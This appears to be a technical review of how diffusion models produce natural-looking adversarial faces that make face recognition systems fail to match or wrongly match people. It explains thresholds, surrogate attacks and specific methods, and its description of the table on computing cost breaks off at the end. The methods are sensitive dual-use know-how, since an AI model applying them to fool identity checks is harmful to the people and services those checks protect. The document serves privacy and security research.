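# Natural-Looking Adversarial Faces Made with Diffusion Models: How They Evade Face Recognition and How Well the Evidence Holds Up

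## How face recognition decides, and what a natural adversarial face is

A natural-looking adversarial face is an altered photograph of a face that looks ordinary to people but that a face recognition system matches to the wrong person or to nobody. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly made these images with diffusion models, the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion. People can alter their photographs before posting them so that companies that scrape the web cannot easily index their faces. Fraudsters can use the same method to try to fool an identity check. In both cases, the result depends on whether a number computed by the recognition system falls above or below a cut-off.

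### From photograph to score

In everyday speech, "facial recognition" covers a whole chain of programs, as *AuraMask* (2026), a paper on photo filters that defeat recognition, points out. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe the stages in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*. First, a detector finds the face in the picture. An alignment program then locates a few landmarks, usually five (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth), rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points sit at fixed positions in a template, and crops away the rest. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised one well-known recogniser's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test, which removes about two thirds of the errors. Alignment also resamples the picture, so anything added to a photograph has to survive that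 step before it can affect the result.

The aligned crop goes into a neural network, which returns the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face from then on. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) used crops of 112 by 112 pixels and embeddings of 512 numbers, and many later systems do the same. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) illustrates how much information is discarded with a surveillance frame of about two million pixel values, which shrinks to five landmarks, then to 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to a single score.

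That score is usually the cosine similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$, which depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 at a right angle and -1 when they are opposite.

Training ties these angles to identity. Deng and colleagues used millions of photographs labelled by person. Each person in the training set gets a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the network learns to point that person's photographs towards it. Before scoring the network, the training procedure adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a photograph and its person's direction. This forces tight clusters, because photographs must lie closer to that direction for the network to score well. Over training, the actual angles shrink from around 90 degrees, which is typical of random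 directions in so many dimensions, to around 30.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) uses an older method based on distances between embeddings. It trains a network on triplets, each with two photographs of one person and one of somebody else, and penalises the network unless the first person's photographs are closer to each other than to the other person's by a set margin. For embeddings of length one, squared distance converts to cosine similarity through $\lVert a-b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$. In the paper's illustration, a squared distance of 1.1 separates pairs of the same person from pairs of different people, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.45.

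Neither training method restricts the network to the features a person would look at. The network can use any pixel pattern that helps it sort the training photographs, so changes that people barely notice can move the embedding a long way.

### The threshold and the false accept rate

The last step compares the score with a threshold $\tau$. Engineers set it from data. They collect the scores of many pairs of different people and choose $\tau$ so that only a small share of those pairs reaches it. That share is the false accept rate, or FAR (some sources call it the false match rate):

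$$\mathrm{FAR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{pairs of different people with } \cos \ge \tau}{\text{all pairs of different people}}$$

A threshold applies only to the recogniser it was set for. Research on adversarial faces often uses four networks, called IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) set each of them to a FAR of 1% on aligned faces and got thresholds of 0.179, 0.271, 0.467 and 0.288 respectively. These correspond to angles between embeddings of about 62 to 80 degrees. A FAR of 1% is quite permissive, because two embeddings need to point in only somewhat similar directions to count as the same person. Many papers copy thresholds from earlier papers instead of measuring them, which distorts some published results.

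Whether a FAR of 1% is tolerable depends on the task. In one-to-one verification, a system checks a face against a single claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. At a FAR of 1%, it accepts about one stranger in a hundred. In one-to-many identification, the system compares a face with every entry in a gallery, and each comparison can produce a false match. At the same FAR, searching a gallery of a million strangers produces an expected 10,000 false matches.

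The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition algorithms, and NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the general formula. If a search of $N$ people is $N$ separate comparisons, the chance that a search for somebody outside the gallery brings up at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - \mathrm{FAR})^N \approx N \times \mathrm{FAR}$$

where the approximation holds only while $N \times \mathrm{FAR}$ is well below one. Even at a FAR of one in a million, a gallery of a million gives a 63% chance of a false match. NIST adds that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work by separate comparisons, and that some of these hold their false matches steady as the gallery grows. For those the formula fails and only a trial will do.

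Working systems therefore use far stricter thresholds than the 1% used in laboratory tests. The British National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives figures for searches of about 180,000 custody images using the software behind the UK's Police National Database. This software scores matches on its own scale, so its thresholds are not comparable with the ones above.

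At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 91.9% of the people who were in the database and returned no matches for people who were not. When the threshold was lowered to 0.80, it found 99.0%, but it also returned a match in 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database. At 0.70, it found 99.8%, but the rate of false matches rose to 32.6%.

If the software compares images one by one, NIST's formula converts these false matches to a rough FAR of about one in 6.6 million comparisons at a threshold of 0.80, and one in 450,000 at 0.70. Even the loosest of these settings is therefore thousands of times stricter than a FAR of 1%. These figures are averages, and the rates differ widely between groups. At 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for White women.

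Some searches use no threshold. In slides from 2025, Grother separates "lights out" identification, in which the system automatically treats the top result as correct, from investigation, in which it returns a ranked list for a person to review. The police case is an investigation in this sense. When the National Physical Laboratory ran searches with the threshold off, the right person was at the top of the list in 3,510 of 3,513.

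### Dodging and impersonation

Write $f$ for the recogniser, which turns a photograph into an embedding, and $x'$ for the altered photograph. Dodging succeeds when the altered face no longer matches a reference photograph $r$ of the same person:

$$\cos(f(x'), f(r)) < \tau$$

Impersonation succeeds when it matches a photograph $t$ of a chosen other person:

$$\cos(f(x'), f(t)) \ge \tau$$

Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and general papers on adversarial attacks use the terms "untargeted" and "targeted" attacks. In *DiffProtect*, Liu, Lau and Chellappa (2023) write the same conditions with distances, which flips the inequality signs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered images that meet the condition. Privacy researchers call it the protection success rate.

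Dodging requires a score below the threshold and impersonation requires one above it, so raising the threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Suppose an altered photograph scores 0.30 against its owner and 0.35 against a target. At a threshold of 0.27, it impersonates the target but fails to dodge. At 0.40, it dodges but no longer impersonates anyone. A higher threshold also causes more misses when there is no attacker. In the police figures, the software missed 8.1% of the people it should have found at a threshold of 0.90, but only 0.2% at 0.70.

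A photograph that successfully impersonates someone may still fail to dodge, meaning that it still matches its owner. Suppose two people's embeddings are at right angles, which is roughly typical for strangers. An embedding halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and scores 0.71 against both, far above all four thresholds that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured. An altered photograph with that embedding would match both the target and its owner. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which successful impersonation did not guarantee a successful dodge against recognisers the attacker could not inspect. This matters to people who alter photographs for privacy, because a photograph that matches a stranger may still identify them.

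To drop out of a ranked list of 200 candidates drawn from 180,000 images, the true match has to score below the 200th-best stranger, which corresponds to a FAR of about 0.11%. That is less demanding than dodging at 1%, where on average 1,800 strangers would score higher than the true match. This assumes the gallery has only one photograph of the person. Each additional one is another chance for the search to find a match.

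### White-box, black-box and surrogates

To make an adversarial image, an attacker has to know which changes move the score. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the recogniser's architecture and parameters and can compute a gradient, which measures how much making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would shift the score. Following the gradient step by step quickly produces an image that crosses the threshold.

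Commercial recognisers are black boxes whose owners publish neither code nor parameters. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, a paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues on images in general, describes two ways to attack a black box. The attacker can send the target many queries and use the answers to build the image. Or, as in most of the face literature, the attacker can build the image against a surrogate, which is a recogniser they can inspect, and hope that it also works on the hidden one. If it does, the image has transferred. Liu and colleagues add up the losses of several surrogates so that the image does not depend on the quirks of any single one.

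Attacks transfer because networks trained for the same task tend to learn some of the same patterns, but transfer isn't guaranteed. Chen and colleagues argue that the fine-grained noise used in classical attacks overfits by exploiting peculiarities of the surrogate, and that broader, meaningful changes to the picture transfer better. They also concede that before diffusion models, attacks that made such changes transferred less well than noise did.

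### What "unrestricted" changes

Classical attacks limit the size of the change. They add noise to a photograph $x$ under a bound such as

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which means that no colour value in any pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice is 16 steps on the usual scale of 255. The bound does a quiet second job. If the change is small enough, the researcher can assume that the picture still shows what it showed before, and nobody needs to check.

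Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the bound. Let $o(x)$ be the label that people give an image and $f(x)$ the label that a classifier gives it. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image for which

$$o(x) \ne f(x)$$

Every bounded example also fits this definition, as do many images that fall outside any bound. Song and colleagues showed the difference with a defended classifier of handwritten digits. A mathematical guarantee covered 94.2% of the test digits against any change up to a given size. They then generated new digits from scratch, and 88.8% of these fooled the classifier while people read them correctly. The guarantee still held, because it covered only small changes to existing images and the new digits were not made that way.

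Without the bound, researchers have to check what people see in the images. Song and colleagues showed every image to five paid workers and took the majority answer. The definition of an unrestricted attack depends on human judgment, so a paper that omits this check has not fully shown that its images qualify.

Researchers have since used the term in different ways. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, however they had obtained it. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, argues that the term has lost precision and offers a narrower definition, in which the adversarial image derives from a reference image and the change is imperceptible. The narrower definition suits adversarial faces better because they nearly always start from a real photograph, although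 make-up and filters are plainly visible and so don't meet the requirement that the change be imperceptible.

In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, three noise attacks change each colour value by at most 6.3% of its range. The team's own diffusion attack changes at least one value by 84% of its range, yet most people would find the resulting picture less conspicuous. Slightly shifting a shadow edge or a strand of hair can produce a difference that large.

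### A real-looking photograph, and the same person

People judge an altered face by whether it looks like a real photograph and whether it still looks like the same person, while they judge an altered digit only by which digit it shows. Papers often use "natural" to cover both criteria for faces, but an image can easily meet one and fail the other. For example, a noisy snapshot clearly shows the same person but has obviously been tampered with, while a flawless portrait with a narrower jaw and different eyes looks real but shows someone else.

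In the second failure, the edit turns the sitter into a different person, so a recogniser that reports no match is right and has not been fooled. Impersonation has a similar problem. An edit that makes the sitter look like the target may well succeed, but a human guard would make the same mistake. Attack success rates still count such images as successes, so they mean little without evidence about whether the face still looks like the sitter.

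Liu and colleagues found that their edited faces sometimes took on local features of the target, such as the shape of the face, so they added a penalty that keeps the eyes, nose, mouth and outline where they were. This does not guarantee that a friend would recognise the result. Le and Carlsson, in *DiffPrivate*, explicitly aim at both goals and compare the effect of their edits to a "beauty filter". They also describe older anonymisation tools, such as StyleID, which have the different aim of making a face unrecognisable to people.

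Imperceptibility is stricter than either demand, since it requires that a viewer could hardly tell the altered image from the original when comparing them side by side. *AuraMask* questions whether it is the right goal, and explores visible changes in the style of popular photo filters. People who post pictures of themselves already accept visible edits they like.

### From pixel noise to diffusion

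The field grew out of a 2013 discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that tiny, calculated changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face recognition with a pattern printed on glasses frames, in *Accessorize to a Crime*. The frames covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). The researchers could change those pixels by any amount, but the pattern had to be smooth and keep working while the wearer moved. The first frames were garish, but Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later trained a generative network to produce less conspicuous ones, in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019). Others later hid patterns on medical bandages and face masks, according to *Face De-Identification* (2026).

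The tools Fawkes and LowKey introduced adding noise to one's own photographs before posting them online. The noise worked to a degree, but users could often see it. Researchers then turned to generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has a generator, which makes images from random codes, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Training them against each other pushes the generator to make realistic pictures. With a GAN, the adversarial change could look like something people expect to see on a face. Some methods altered facial attributes. AMT-GAN, published in 2022, transferred make-up from another picture, and CLIP2Protect, published a year later, let the user describe the make-up in words.

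Liu and colleagues, who were proposing a replacement, list several weaknesses of these methods. Success rates could be lower than for attacks that add noise, because the output was limited to what the GAN could generate. Most of the methods needed new training for each target. Make-up transfer changed people's appearance drastically and worked better for women than for men. Their 2023 method, DiffProtect, used a diffusion model instead, and they believed it was the first adversarial attack of any kind to do so. Chen and colleagues make the same claim for their method. DiffAM applied diffusion to make-up transfer in 2024, and more diffusion-based face methods have followed steadily.

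### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$ in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step, where the image is almost intact, to nearly 0 at the last step, $T$, where almost only noise remains. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, image and noise have equal weight. This forward process needs no learning.

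The learning goes into the way back. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number, and training teaches it to predict the noise by making the squared error $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$ as small as possible over a very large set of images. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, since one can solve the first formula for $x_0$:

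$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

From heavy noise this estimate is poor, so the model approaches the image gradually. It estimates the clean image, mixes back slightly less noise than before, and repeats:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

This version of the step, known as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model), adds no new randomness, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. One can also run the steps backwards, to a good approximation, from a real photograph to the noise that would produce it. This backward run, called DDIM inversion, makes the model useful for editing. An editor can invert a photograph, change the result slightly and denoise it again, and the denoising will move the image towards the kind the network was trained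 on. Chen and colleagues attribute the natural look of their adversarial images to this effect, since denoising removes the fine grain that makes noise attacks noticeable.

Running the diffusion process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. A latent diffusion model, of which Stable Diffusion is the best-known example, first compresses the image with an encoder, $z_0 = E(x_0)$, then adds and removes noise in this latent space, and turns the result back into pixels with a decoder, $x = D(z)$. Each latent value affects a whole patch of the picture, so a small change in the latent space slightly alters the texture, shade or contour. According to *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the early denoising steps build the broad content of an image and the late ones refine its details, so a change made early can alter the shape of a face, while the same change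 made late would affect only the skin.

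## How a diffusion model is made to produce an adversarial face

A diffusion model that inverts a photograph and then denoises it produces roughly the same photograph. To get an adversarial face, researchers score the output with face recognisers and adjust part of the process until the score changes in the direction they want. The methods differ mainly in whether they adjust a compact description of the face, the noisy latent, or the network's weights.

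### The shared objective

Write $u$ for whatever a method adjusts, $G(u)$ for the picture that the diffusion model then produces, $x$ for the original photograph and $t$ for a photograph of the target person. With $K$ surrogates $g_1, \dots, g_K$, nearly all the methods solve some version of

$$\min_u \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[1-\cos(g_k(G(u)),\, g_k(t))\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(G(u), x)$$

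The sum is the identity loss, which reaches zero when every surrogate's embedding of the new picture points in the same direction as its embedding of the target. $L_{\text{keep}}$ grows as the picture drifts from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Some methods put a hard limit on the change to $u$, either in addition to this term or in place of it.

The generator $G$ keeps the picture close to ordinary photographs. In a classical noise attack, $u$ is the picture itself and there is no generator to do this.

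Every operation between $u$ and the loss is differentiable, so software can backpropagate the gradient through the surrogate, the decoder and the denoising steps to $u$.

The average similarity across surrogates can be high even when the similarity on one of them is still low. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore weights each surrogate $k$ in proportion to $e^{1-s_k}$, where $s_k$ is the face's current similarity to the target on that surrogate, and updates the weights as the edit proceeds. A surrogate with a similarity of 0.2 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one at 0.6.

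This objective produces impersonation, and most of the methods use it even when their purpose is privacy. Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* that dodging only by maximising the distance from the original can distort the picture. A target gives the search a direction, so for dodging they keep the target term and add the distance term. They use a computer-generated face as the target, so the edited face isn't made to match a real person.

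### DiffProtect in detail

DiffProtect, the 2023 method that brought diffusion models into this field, builds on a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a face photograph into two codes. An encoder network produces the semantic code $z$, which holds the broad content of the face, such as its expression and apparent age. DDIM inversion then produces the noise code $x_T$. The denoising network receives $z$ as an extra input at every step of both inversion and decoding, so the noise code only has to hold what the semantic code leaves out, mostly fine and irregular detail. Decoding the two codes together reconstructs the photograph.

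Liu and colleagues leave the noise code alone and search for a new semantic code $z'$:

$$\min_{z'} \sum_{k}\bigl[1-\cos(g_k(x'),\, g_k(t))\bigr], \qquad x' = \mathrm{Dec}(x_T, z'), \qquad \lVert z'-z\rVert_\infty < \gamma$$

Each round of the search decodes $z'$ into a face, compares that face with the target on every surrogate, and computes how each number in $z'$ affects the loss. The search then changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and resets any number outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

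The limit $\gamma$ has the same form as the pixel bound in a classical attack, but it restricts how far the code that describes the face can move, while individual pixels may change by any amount. A small shift in the code might lift the corners of the mouth. This changes thousands of pixels, but the result still looks like a photograph of somebody smiling. A looser limit makes the attack more successful, but beyond some point the picture no longer shows the same person.

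Liu and colleagues penalise drift towards the target's features using a parsing network, which labels every pixel as skin, hair, nose and so on. The penalty grows as the labels for the original and altered faces differ more. In one of the paper's examples, it restores a square face that had turned heart-shaped. It also lowers the attack's success rate, from 78.4% to 67.7% against one recogniser. Liu and colleagues leave the penalty off by default, so their headline results come from the version that lets the face drift more.

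To test whether the diffusion model itself made a difference, they also ran the same search with a GAN-based autoencoder as the generator. Success rates were 13 to 28 percentage points lower with the GAN across three recognisers and two sets of photographs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because limits on the two models' codes aren't equivalent and one search may have had more freedom than the other. Still, the gap is wide and appears in all six tests.

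The drawback is speed. A full decoding takes $T$ denoising steps and the search decodes in each of its $N$ rounds, which makes $N \times T$ passes through a large network. A faster version, DiffProtect-fast, replaces the decoding with a single step. The inversion has already produced a noisy version of the photograph, $x_s$, at some intermediate step $s$. From there, the formula for the clean estimate gives a preview of the altered face in one pass:

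$$x' \approx \frac{x_s-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_s, s, z')}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}}$$

The noisy image $x_s$ stays the same between rounds and only $z'$ varies, so the search needs about $N$ passes. A full decoding then produces the finished picture. The search tunes the semantic code on rough previews, which probably explains why success in the same test fell from 78.4% to 68.4%. Liu and colleagues found that previews from the middle of the process worked better than those from either end. This is probably because a preview made from almost pure noise is too vague to score reliably, while the semantic code can change little in one made from an almost finished image.

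### DiffPrivate's two modes

Le and Carlsson use the same diffusion autoencoder for Edit, one of the two modes of DiffPrivate. They blend the sitter's semantic code with the target's, searching for a separate blending weight for each number in the code rather than limiting each number to a small range. The term that keeps the picture close to the original compares the positions of facial landmarks before and after the edit. The search stops early if the picture also fools a further recogniser, which the method queries at most three times. Edit can work by changing recognisable attributes such as a smile or lipstick, and the changes are visible.

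Le and Carlsson concede that the Edit mode tends to make the face look more like the target. They trace this to the design of the autoencoder, in which a small change to the semantic code clearly changes the picture. This is useful for edits such as adding a smile, but it makes it hard to change the recogniser's output without visibly changing the face.

For hidden changes they use a second mode, Perturb, which runs on Stable Diffusion and adjusts the latent. Stable Diffusion expects a text prompt. At each step it can combine a prediction made with the prompt and one made with an empty prompt, and the difference between the two steers the picture towards the text. With a real photograph, small errors build up along the way, and the denoised picture can end up well away from the original. A technique called null-text inversion, from earlier work on image editing, corrects this. It keeps the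 network and the prompt fixed and tunes the embedding of the empty prompt, separately for each step, until the denoising path leads back to the photograph. (This embedding is a list of numbers that stands for text, and has nothing to do with the embedding of a face.)

Once the model can reproduce the photograph, the search adjusts the latent. Two kinds of attention map from the denoising network limit how the picture changes. Cross-attention maps show how strongly each word of the prompt relates to each place in the picture. Even a prompt as simple as "a person" produces maps that show where the person is, and Le and Carlsson use them to make a mask that prevents changes outside that area. Self-attention maps show how parts of the picture relate to each other, which reflects its layout. A penalty on changes to the self-attention maps keeps the head and its features roughly in place.

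### Steering the picture during denoising

DiffProtect sets its altered code before decoding begins and leaves it alone until the picture is finished. A different group of methods makes the adversarial change bit by bit, by adding a small push after each denoising step:

$$z'_{t-1} = \mathrm{denoise}(z'_t) + w_t\, \nabla \cos\bigl(g(D(\hat z_0)),\, g(t_{\text{face}})\bigr)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $t_{\text{face}}$ is the target's photograph and $w_t$ is the strength of the push. The gradient uses $\hat z_0$, the clean latent that the model predicts from the current noisy one. Huang and Tang (2025) explain in *ScoreAdv* that recognisers are trained on clean photographs, so their scores for a half-denoised face mean little, and that the prediction is closer to their training images.

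*Adv-Diffusion*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (a different team from DiffProtect's), starts from an idea in cognitive psychology that people recognise a face mostly by regions such as the eyes, nose and cheeks, and much less by hair, ornaments and background. A recogniser also uses those surroundings. The method separates the two kinds of region with a parsing network, then uses the central features as a condition for inpainting, in which a diffusion model fills in part of a picture to fit the rest. The model tends to reproduce the eyes and nose as they were, and the adversarial changes are concentrated around them. Changes to hair and background can affect a recogniser only if they remain in the image after the alignment crop, which limits what the method can gain from them.

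The push weakens as the randomness in each denoising step shrinks towards the end. The largest changes therefore come while the picture is still rough, and later steps can smooth them into it. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute better image quality to this weakening. Wang, Lu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, say that Adv-Diffusion damages the background and transfers poorly.

**DiffAIM.** That competing method, DiffAIM, begins with a different kind of inversion. Its sampler adds some noise at every step, and the inversion works out exactly which noise would carry each noisy version of the photograph to the next. With these noise maps stored, the model can reproduce the photograph without any tuning. The pushes then follow the gradient of an objective with three terms:

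$$\max \; \sum_k w_k \cos\bigl(g_k(D(\hat z_0)), g_k(t_{\text{face}})\bigr) \;-\; \cos\bigl(h(z'_t), h(z_t)\bigr) \;-\; \lambda\sum_j \lVert A_j(z'_t)-A_j(z_t)\rVert^2$$

The first term increases the face's similarity to the target, as measured by the surrogate models. The second moves the picture's content away from the original. In this term, $h$ is the features in the middle layer of the denoising network, and $z_t$ is the latent on the undisturbed path back to the photograph. The third term compares self-attention maps $A_j$ to preserve the layout.

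The second term measures the distance between the altered face and the sitter in the middle layer of the denoising network. Wang, Lu and colleagues first tried to lower the similarity between the two faces on the surrogates themselves, but this produced visible flaws around the eyes and mouth. They switched to the middle layer because earlier research had found that changes there alter the meaning of a picture without spoiling it. The success rate rose only slightly, from 77.3% to 79.7% in one test, so the main benefit is to appearance.

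DiffAIM begins its pushes late because the early steps set the overall shape of the face, and pushing throughout the process produced severe distortions. Wang, Lu and colleagues also found that a recogniser's response was spread across the predicted face at first and later concentrated on the eyes, nose and cheeks, just as the diffusion model was filling in those details. Changing the details at that stage can therefore move the score without disturbing the shape. Starting earlier raised the success rate but made the pictures worse.

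**ScoreAdv**, Huang and Tang's method, can generate a new adversarial picture from random noise, without a starting photograph, much as Song and colleagues generated their digits. To make the result resemble a particular photograph, the method computes a saliency map, which marks the regions that contribute most to the model's decision. At each step it blends a noised copy of the photograph into those regions. After a complete run, it uses the finished picture to improve the starting noise and begins again. The main results for ScoreAdv concern object classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about faces than the other methods' results.

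### Make-up as a disguise for the change

An adversarial change to a face can be visible without seeming out of place if it looks like make-up. But make-up is hard to describe precisely enough in a prompt, which can specify red lipstick but not easily the shade, the intensity or where the colour should stop.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffAM*, get around this by working backwards. They take a reference photograph $y$ of somebody wearing make-up and use a diffusion model to remove it, which a short text prompt can guide well enough. This gives a second picture $\hat y$ of the same face without make-up. They then compare the two in CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a common space so that a picture lies near its description. With $E$ for CLIP's image encoder, the difference $E(y)-E(\hat y)$ is a direction that stands for that particular make-up. A second diffusion model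 learns to move the user's photograph $x$ the same way:

$$L_{\text{dir}} = 1 - \cos\bigl(E(x')-E(x),\; E(y)-E(\hat y)\bigr)$$

A second loss matches the colours of three facial regions to the reference, because a direction does not fix the amount of make-up or its exact colour. The identity loss, averaged over the surrogates, then favours make-up that also impersonates the target.

DiffAM adjusts the weights of the denoising network, whereas DiffProtect adjusts a code for one photograph. Sun and colleagues trained the network on 200 photographs and then applied it to others, so one round of training can be used for many pictures. But Salar and colleagues point out that the network needs retraining for every new target, and Kwon and Zhang (2025), in *MASQUE*, add that every make-up reference needs its own training.

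Sun and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuning causes errors that accumulate over the denoising steps and change things unrelated to make-up. Because make-up is a fine detail that takes shape late in denoising, they invert the photograph only part of the way, which preserves the shape of the face and saves time.

MASQUE returns to text prompts but confines their effect. It compares the prompt with the names of facial regions, so that a request for red lipstick yields a mask over the lips. Inside the mask, a loss strengthens the network's attention to the words about make-up. Outside it, the method copies the latent from a parallel run that simply reproduces the photograph:

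$$z = M \cdot z_{\text{edit}} + (1-M)\cdot z_{\text{rec}}$$

Here $M$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 elsewhere. The background and the rest of the face stay close to the original, but a small mask leaves less room for the adversarial change.

### Adapters and newer generators

Two methods from 2026, Adv-TGD and DiffAttack, train a small adapter for each pair of source and target photographs. An adapter is a set of extra weights attached to a large model whose own weights stay fixed. Like DiffAM, these methods change how the network denoises, but they train far fewer weights. However, each new pair needs a new adapter, so the training can't be reused for a user's next photograph, whereas DiffAM's can.

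Two unrelated methods are called DiffAttack. The older one, by Chen and colleagues, is for images in general and works on latents and attention maps; the newer one is the face method. Huang and Tang compare their own method with the older DiffAttack in their tests on object classifiers. Results for one DiffAttack are not evidence about the other.

Flux-Guard, also from 2026, uses a newer generator. The identity loss is fairly easy to use with a different generator because it requires only an image to score and a gradient. The inversion and the attention maps are harder to carry over because they depend on the internals of a particular network.

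### How denoising can erase the attack

All these methods rely on denoising to make the picture look natural, but denoising can also remove the adversarial changes. The network was trained only on clean images, so when a latent contains a faint pattern that ordinary photographs lack, the network is likely to treat some of it as noise and remove it. When Le and Carlsson designed the Perturb mode, they expected a diffusion model to cancel hidden changes that did not match the visible picture, so they made their changes deep inside the process.

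Salar and colleagues focus on this effect, which they call diffusion purification after the defence that cleans images in the same way. They argue that the identity-related changes that fool a recogniser are small and fine-grained, and that each denoising step weakens them by moving the latent back towards ordinary faces.

A little algebra helps to show what this does to the search. Suppose the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the latent. After the remaining denoising steps, the finished latent $z_0$ has changed by approximately

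$$\Delta z_0 \approx J\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how those steps pass on small changes. It shrinks the directions that look like noise and largely preserves those that turn one plausible face into another. When the gradient of the identity loss runs back through the same steps, the search already favours changes that will survive. Purification then narrows the choice of useful changes, and those that remain tend to be broad, such as a different jaw or a darker brow. These are also the changes that people notice most easily.

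To weaken the effect, Salar and colleagues use the same tool as Le and Carlsson, the tuned embedding of the empty prompt. They work on Stable Diffusion with no text prompt at all. First they invert the photograph as far as a chosen step, which gives a series of latents $z_t$. Then, for each step on the way back, they tune the embedding $\varnothing_t$ so that denoising lands on the stored latent:

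$$\min_{\varnothing_t} \bigl\lVert z_{t-1} - \bar z_{t-1}(\varnothing_t) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar z_{t-1}(\varnothing_t)$ is the latent that the step produces. Without this tuning, the reconstructed photographs were too smooth, most noticeably in the skin and hair. Salar and colleagues then freeze the tuned embeddings and search for an adversarial latent.

According to Salar and colleagues, embeddings tuned on a clean photograph also protect an adversarial change because they make the network keep the details of its input in general, including the change. A network that no longer smooths away pores and stray hairs is also less likely to smooth away a faint adversarial pattern across the cheek.

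They do not limit how far the latent can move, because a limit would weaken the attack. Without a limit, the face could start to look like the target, so they penalise changes to the self-attention maps, as DiffAIM does.

The researchers tested the design by switching each part on and off and varying the step at which the search begins. Starting further back, where the latent is noisier, leaves more denoising steps between the change and the finished picture. Without the tuned embeddings, success and image quality both fell as the starting point moved back. The embeddings raised success, especially for the noisier starting points, and kept quality fairly steady. Removing the self-attention penalty raised success further but made the pictures worse, possibly because the faces moved closer to the target.

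One would expect this pattern if purification were the problem, but the evidence is indirect. Success rates do not measure how much of a given change survives denoising, and the embeddings also improve the whole reconstruction. A direct test would track the same change through denoising with and without the embeddings, and measure how much remained at the end.

DiffAIM's results seem to show the opposite, since an earlier start made that method more successful. This is probably because the two methods make their changes at different times. Salar and colleagues alter the latent once, and every later step can weaken the change. DiffAIM makes a new change after each step to replace what the network removes, so an earlier start adds more changes as well as more denoising.

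Salar and colleagues also attribute DiffProtect's lower success to purification, but that explanation fits less well here. DiffProtect changes the semantic code, which guides the network at every step toward the face to produce, rather than hiding a faint pattern in the noisy image. Denoising therefore carries out the change instead of removing it. Salar and colleagues also cite the limit DiffProtect places on how far its code may move, which is meant to protect the shape of the face. That limit may account for much of the gap.

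For dodging, the conflict is more direct. Kwon and Zhang note that denoising is meant to reproduce the original photograph, while the adversarial loss pushes the result away from it. In their experiments, this conflict made both image quality and attack success unstable. They therefore measure the loss against a second photograph of the same person, so that denoising leads back to one photograph while the loss pushes away from another. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because both photographs show the same person. Kwon and Zhang also make the adversarial changes only in the later steps, after the coarse structure has settled.

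Huang and Tang suggest one reason ScoreAdv resists defences. A change that has survived many rounds of denoising during its creation may also survive a defender's attempt to clean the picture.

### Computing cost

The computation and memory a method needs depend on how many gradients it computes and how far back each one is propagated. Propagating a gradient through a series of denoising steps takes a lot of memory because it requires the intermediate results of every step. Le and Carlsson name this memory use as one of their two main obstacles, and they chose Stable Diffusion partly because its compressed latent space reduces it.

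| Method | What it adjusts | How far back the gradient runs | Work for each new photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
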